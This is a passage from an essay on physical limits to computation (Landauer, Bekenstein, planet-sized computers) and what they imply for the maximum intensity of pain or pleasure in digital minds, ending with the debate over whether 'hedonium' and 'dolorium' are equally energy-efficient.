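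The $7\times10^{21}$ figure isn't a strict ceiling on what the brain computes, because the brain's steps may not resemble floating-point operations. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in an old one, which is little help if the old bridge is steel. For example, multiplying two primes loses no information except their order, so recovering the primes from the product needn't erase anything, yet it can take an enormous number of operations. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than $7\times10^{21}$ operations per second, partly because the brain's parts are so wasteful that a single spike gives off more than ten billion times $kT$.

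These estimates are of the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to have its feelings. A computer that could do everything a brain can do might feel nothing. The worst human pain might also use only a small part of the brain's computation, in which case a mind could feel it with far fewer than $10^{15}$ operations per second.

### Heat and delay in one large mind

Building more hardware provides more computation, but the parts of a single mind must also exchange signals. Sandberg argues that a human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds. A humanlike mind running at normal speed could therefore stretch about 30,000 kilometres, which light crosses in a tenth of a second, before signal delays slowed it down. The limit would be 30 kilometres for a mind running a thousand times as fast and 30 metres for one running a million times as fast.

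According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a signal between two random points in a sphere of radius $R$ takes $36R/35c$ seconds on average. In the human brain, delays range from a few to about 100 milliseconds. A larger mind could cope with longer delays by running slowly, or by leaving fast decisions to its parts, as Sandberg thinks human brains do. People often react before they are conscious of what they are reacting to. But in a very large mind, the parts might be so independent that they were separate minds, each with its own feelings. Joining them up would then increase the amount of experience without making any of it more intense.

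Heat is harder to escape as a computer grows, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Suppose a solid sphere gives off $P$ watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating heat into space. Its radius can't exceed

$$r_{\max}=\frac{3\sigma T^4}{P},$$

where $T$ is the highest surface temperature it can tolerate and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $5.67\times10^{-8}$. A brain gives off about 13,000 watts per cubic metre. A sphere with the same heat density could be at most 12 centimetres in radius if its surface had to stay at body temperature. At 1,000 K, about the most that Sandberg expects molecular machinery to survive, the limit would be 13 metres. Circulating coolant and large radiators would allow much bigger computers, but they take up space and lengthen the delays.

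A colder computer can erase more bits per joule but fewer per second, because it radiates heat more slowly. At 30 K, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 K, but the same surface radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat. The computer could therefore erase only a thousandth as many bits per second.

Sandberg imagined a planet-sized computer called Zeus to show how these limits combine. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, and communication links fill most of its volume. At 4 K, it can radiate only about $10^{10}$ watts, which is enough for $2.6\times10^{32}$ bit erasures per second.

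Sandberg says that Zeus has $5\times10^{37}$ processing nodes, but this can't be right, because nodes of the size he gives would take up more than 400,000 times the volume of the whole sphere. The layer he describes has room for about $5\times10^{28}$. If each switches once every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), Zeus performs about $5\times10^{40}$ operations per second. At most one in 200 million of these can erase a bit, so Zeus would have to compute almost entirely reversibly. A signal would take 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface, and each node would switch 30 billion times in that time.

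Uranos, another of Sandberg's examples, is a swarm of computers orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. It could use $3\times10^{25}$ watts and erase about $8\times10^{45}$ bits per second, but a signal between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. Uranos has far more power than Zeus, but this delay makes it much harder to imagine Uranos having a single pain.

### Why bits limit resolution and not range

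The Bekenstein bound might seem to limit the intensity of feeling, since a mind with finite memory can only represent so much. But it takes very little memory to name a level of intensity. Picking one of $n$ levels requires

$$\log_2 n$$

bits, rounded up to a whole number. Eleven levels, as on a 0–10 scale, need 4 bits, and a million levels need 20.

Even extremely fine scales need few bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations since it began. A scale with one level for each operation would need 399 bits.

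Information theory limits how many levels of pain a mind can distinguish with a given number of bits, but not how intense the worst level can be. Suppose one mind's pains range in intensity from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, and both can distinguish 1,024 levels. Each needs 10 bits to represent its current level, though the second mind's worst pain is a thousand times as intense. Another 10 bits would let the first mind distinguish about a million levels between 0 and 1, but its worst pain would still be 1.

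However, a feeling may be more than a label. A thermometer shows a higher temperature with a longer column of liquid. If pain works like this, with each extra unit of intensity requiring another active component, then a pain of intensity 1,000 needs 1,000 components, even though 10 bits are enough to label it. More intense feelings would then use more matter or energy. But this would follow from how feelings represent intensity, which information theory doesn't determine.

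### From computation to feeling

A physical limit becomes a limit on welfare only if we have a conversion rule, a formula that gives the intensity of a feeling for a given amount of computation. Let $x$ be a mind's computing power in multiples of a human brain's, taking the brain's as $10^{15}$ operations per second. Let the worst human pain have an intensity of 1. Three simple rules that agree about humans are:

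- **Linear:** $v=x$. Twice the computation makes the pain twice as intense.
- **Logarithmic:** $v=\log_2(1+x)$. Once $x$ is large, each doubling adds about 1.
- **Saturating:** $v=2x/(1+x)$. Intensity levels off at 2.

The table applies each rule to the same budgets. It assumes that the mind uses all its computation for a single pain and that each operation in the 20-watt computer erases 8 bits.

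| Computer | Computing power, in brains | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 watts at the Landauer limit | 900,000 | 900,000 | 20 | Just under 2 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | $5.4\times10^{35}$ | $5.4\times10^{35}$ | 119 | Just under 2 |

On the linear rule, a computer using no more power than a brain could feel pain almost a million times as bad as any human's. On the logarithmic rule, even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could feel pain only 119 times as bad. Parfit argued that the life of Nozick's utility monster would have to be millions of times as good as anyone else's. On the logarithmic rule, that would require more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times a human brain's computing power. That number has over 300,000 digits, while the universe's total number of operations has 121 digits.

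A rule's exact formula matters as well as its general shape. If we replace the logarithmic rule with $v=\log_2(1+10x)/\log_2 11$, the human maximum is still 1, but the 20-watt computer reaches only about 7 instead of 20. No experiment on humans has shown which version is closer to the truth.

We also have to choose which physical quantity to convert. Zeus performs about $5\times10^{25}$ times as many operations per second as a human brain, but it gives off only 500 million times as much heat. Even if we were sure the rule was linear, using operations instead of heat would change the answer by a factor of $10^{17}$.

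The logarithmic rule also favours many small minds over one large one if the aim is to maximise total welfare. A 20-watt computer could run either one mind with a pleasure of intensity 20 or 900,000 minds with pleasures of intensity 1, and the small minds would together have 45,000 times as much pleasure.

### Hedonium and dolorium

Some writers have tried to compare pleasure and pain by the energy each requires, but they have not settled on a conversion rule. Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) discusses "hedonium", computing hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium", hardware designed to produce the most pain. Shulman points out that the Sun gives off many times more energy than all life on Earth uses. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources on either material, the pleasure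 or pain produced would far exceed that of all humans and animals.

Shulman assumes by default that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. He reasons that pleasure and pain place similar demands on a mind, since both involve conscious reflection, memory and decision-making. Evolution may have given animals stronger pains than pleasures, but hedonium doesn't have to find food or avoid predators, so its designers could set its pleasure to the maximum.

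This assumption matters a lot to a utilitarian who subtracts total pain from total pleasure. Suppose a civilisation spends 55% of its energy on hedonium and 45% on dolorium. If $H=D=1$, each 100 joules produces a net 10 units of pleasure. If pain is twice as efficient ($D=2$), each 100 joules produces a net 35 units of pain. The balance turns negative once $D$ is more than about 1.22 times $H$.

In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be more painful states than pleasant ones. He added that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves in the body, while pleasure seems hard to produce. His main argument, based on entropy, was that pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain if it requires a rare, orderly state and pain is a common, disorderly one.

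Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to injury and dysfunction, and that artificial minds needn't copy this. Bodies can detect damage in a particular place, such as a burn on the hand, so it makes sense that animals have nerves leading fairly directly to pain. It is harder to detect whether life is going well, so pleasure has less direct triggers. An engineer could give pleasure a trigger as simple as those for pain.

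The Landauer limit lets us estimate how much Gwern's entropy argument could matter. Suppose that one in ten of a mind's possible states is agonising and only one in a million is blissful. Putting the mind into an agonising state from an unknown starting state means erasing at least 3.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a blissful state. At room temperature, the difference in minimum energy is about $5\times10^{-20}$ joules, which is negligible.

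Bliss might be far rarer than this, but the energy needed to reach it can't exceed the energy needed to set every bit in the mind, which is about 3 microjoules for a mind with $10^{15}$ bits. This energy would matter only if the blissful state kept breaking down. Resetting the whole memory ten times a second would use about 30 microwatts, more than an ideal computer would need to match a brain.

Gwern's last point was that a mind may care about the outside world. If a well-informed mind is satisfied only when the universe is arranged in a certain way, then satisfying it takes as much energy as arranging the universe that way. This is a good objection if welfare consists in fulfilling desires, but not if it consists in feeling good, since hedonium could feel blissful without knowing anything about its surroundings.

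Physics supports part of Shulman's symmetry, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same whether the bit belongs to a pleasure or a pain. But this shows only that a joule can power the same amount of computation in both cases. The symmetry also requires each operation to produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium.

Knutsson objects that nobody has defined the units needed to make this comparison. Suppose one machine produces bliss and another agony, and each uses 100 joules per minute. If someone who has felt both would accept a minute of agony in exchange for a minute of bliss, we might say that $H=D$. But if we instead count noticeable steps from neutral, and the bliss is 50 steps above it and the agony 200 steps below, we might say that $D=4H$, even though the machines and their energy use are the same.

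Counting neurons wouldn't settle whether $H$ and $D$ are equal, because, as Knutsson points out, we can't compare how many neurons a pleasure and a pain of the same size use until we know what makes them the same size. He allows that $H$ and $D$ might be equal under some definition of "same size", but that definition might not be the one that matters morally.

Knutsson adds that Shulman's claim leaves out the work of designing and building the hardware and writing its software. Even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient once running, one could be much easier to create than the other. If Gwern is right that pain is easier to cause than pleasure, dolorium might be easier to develop.
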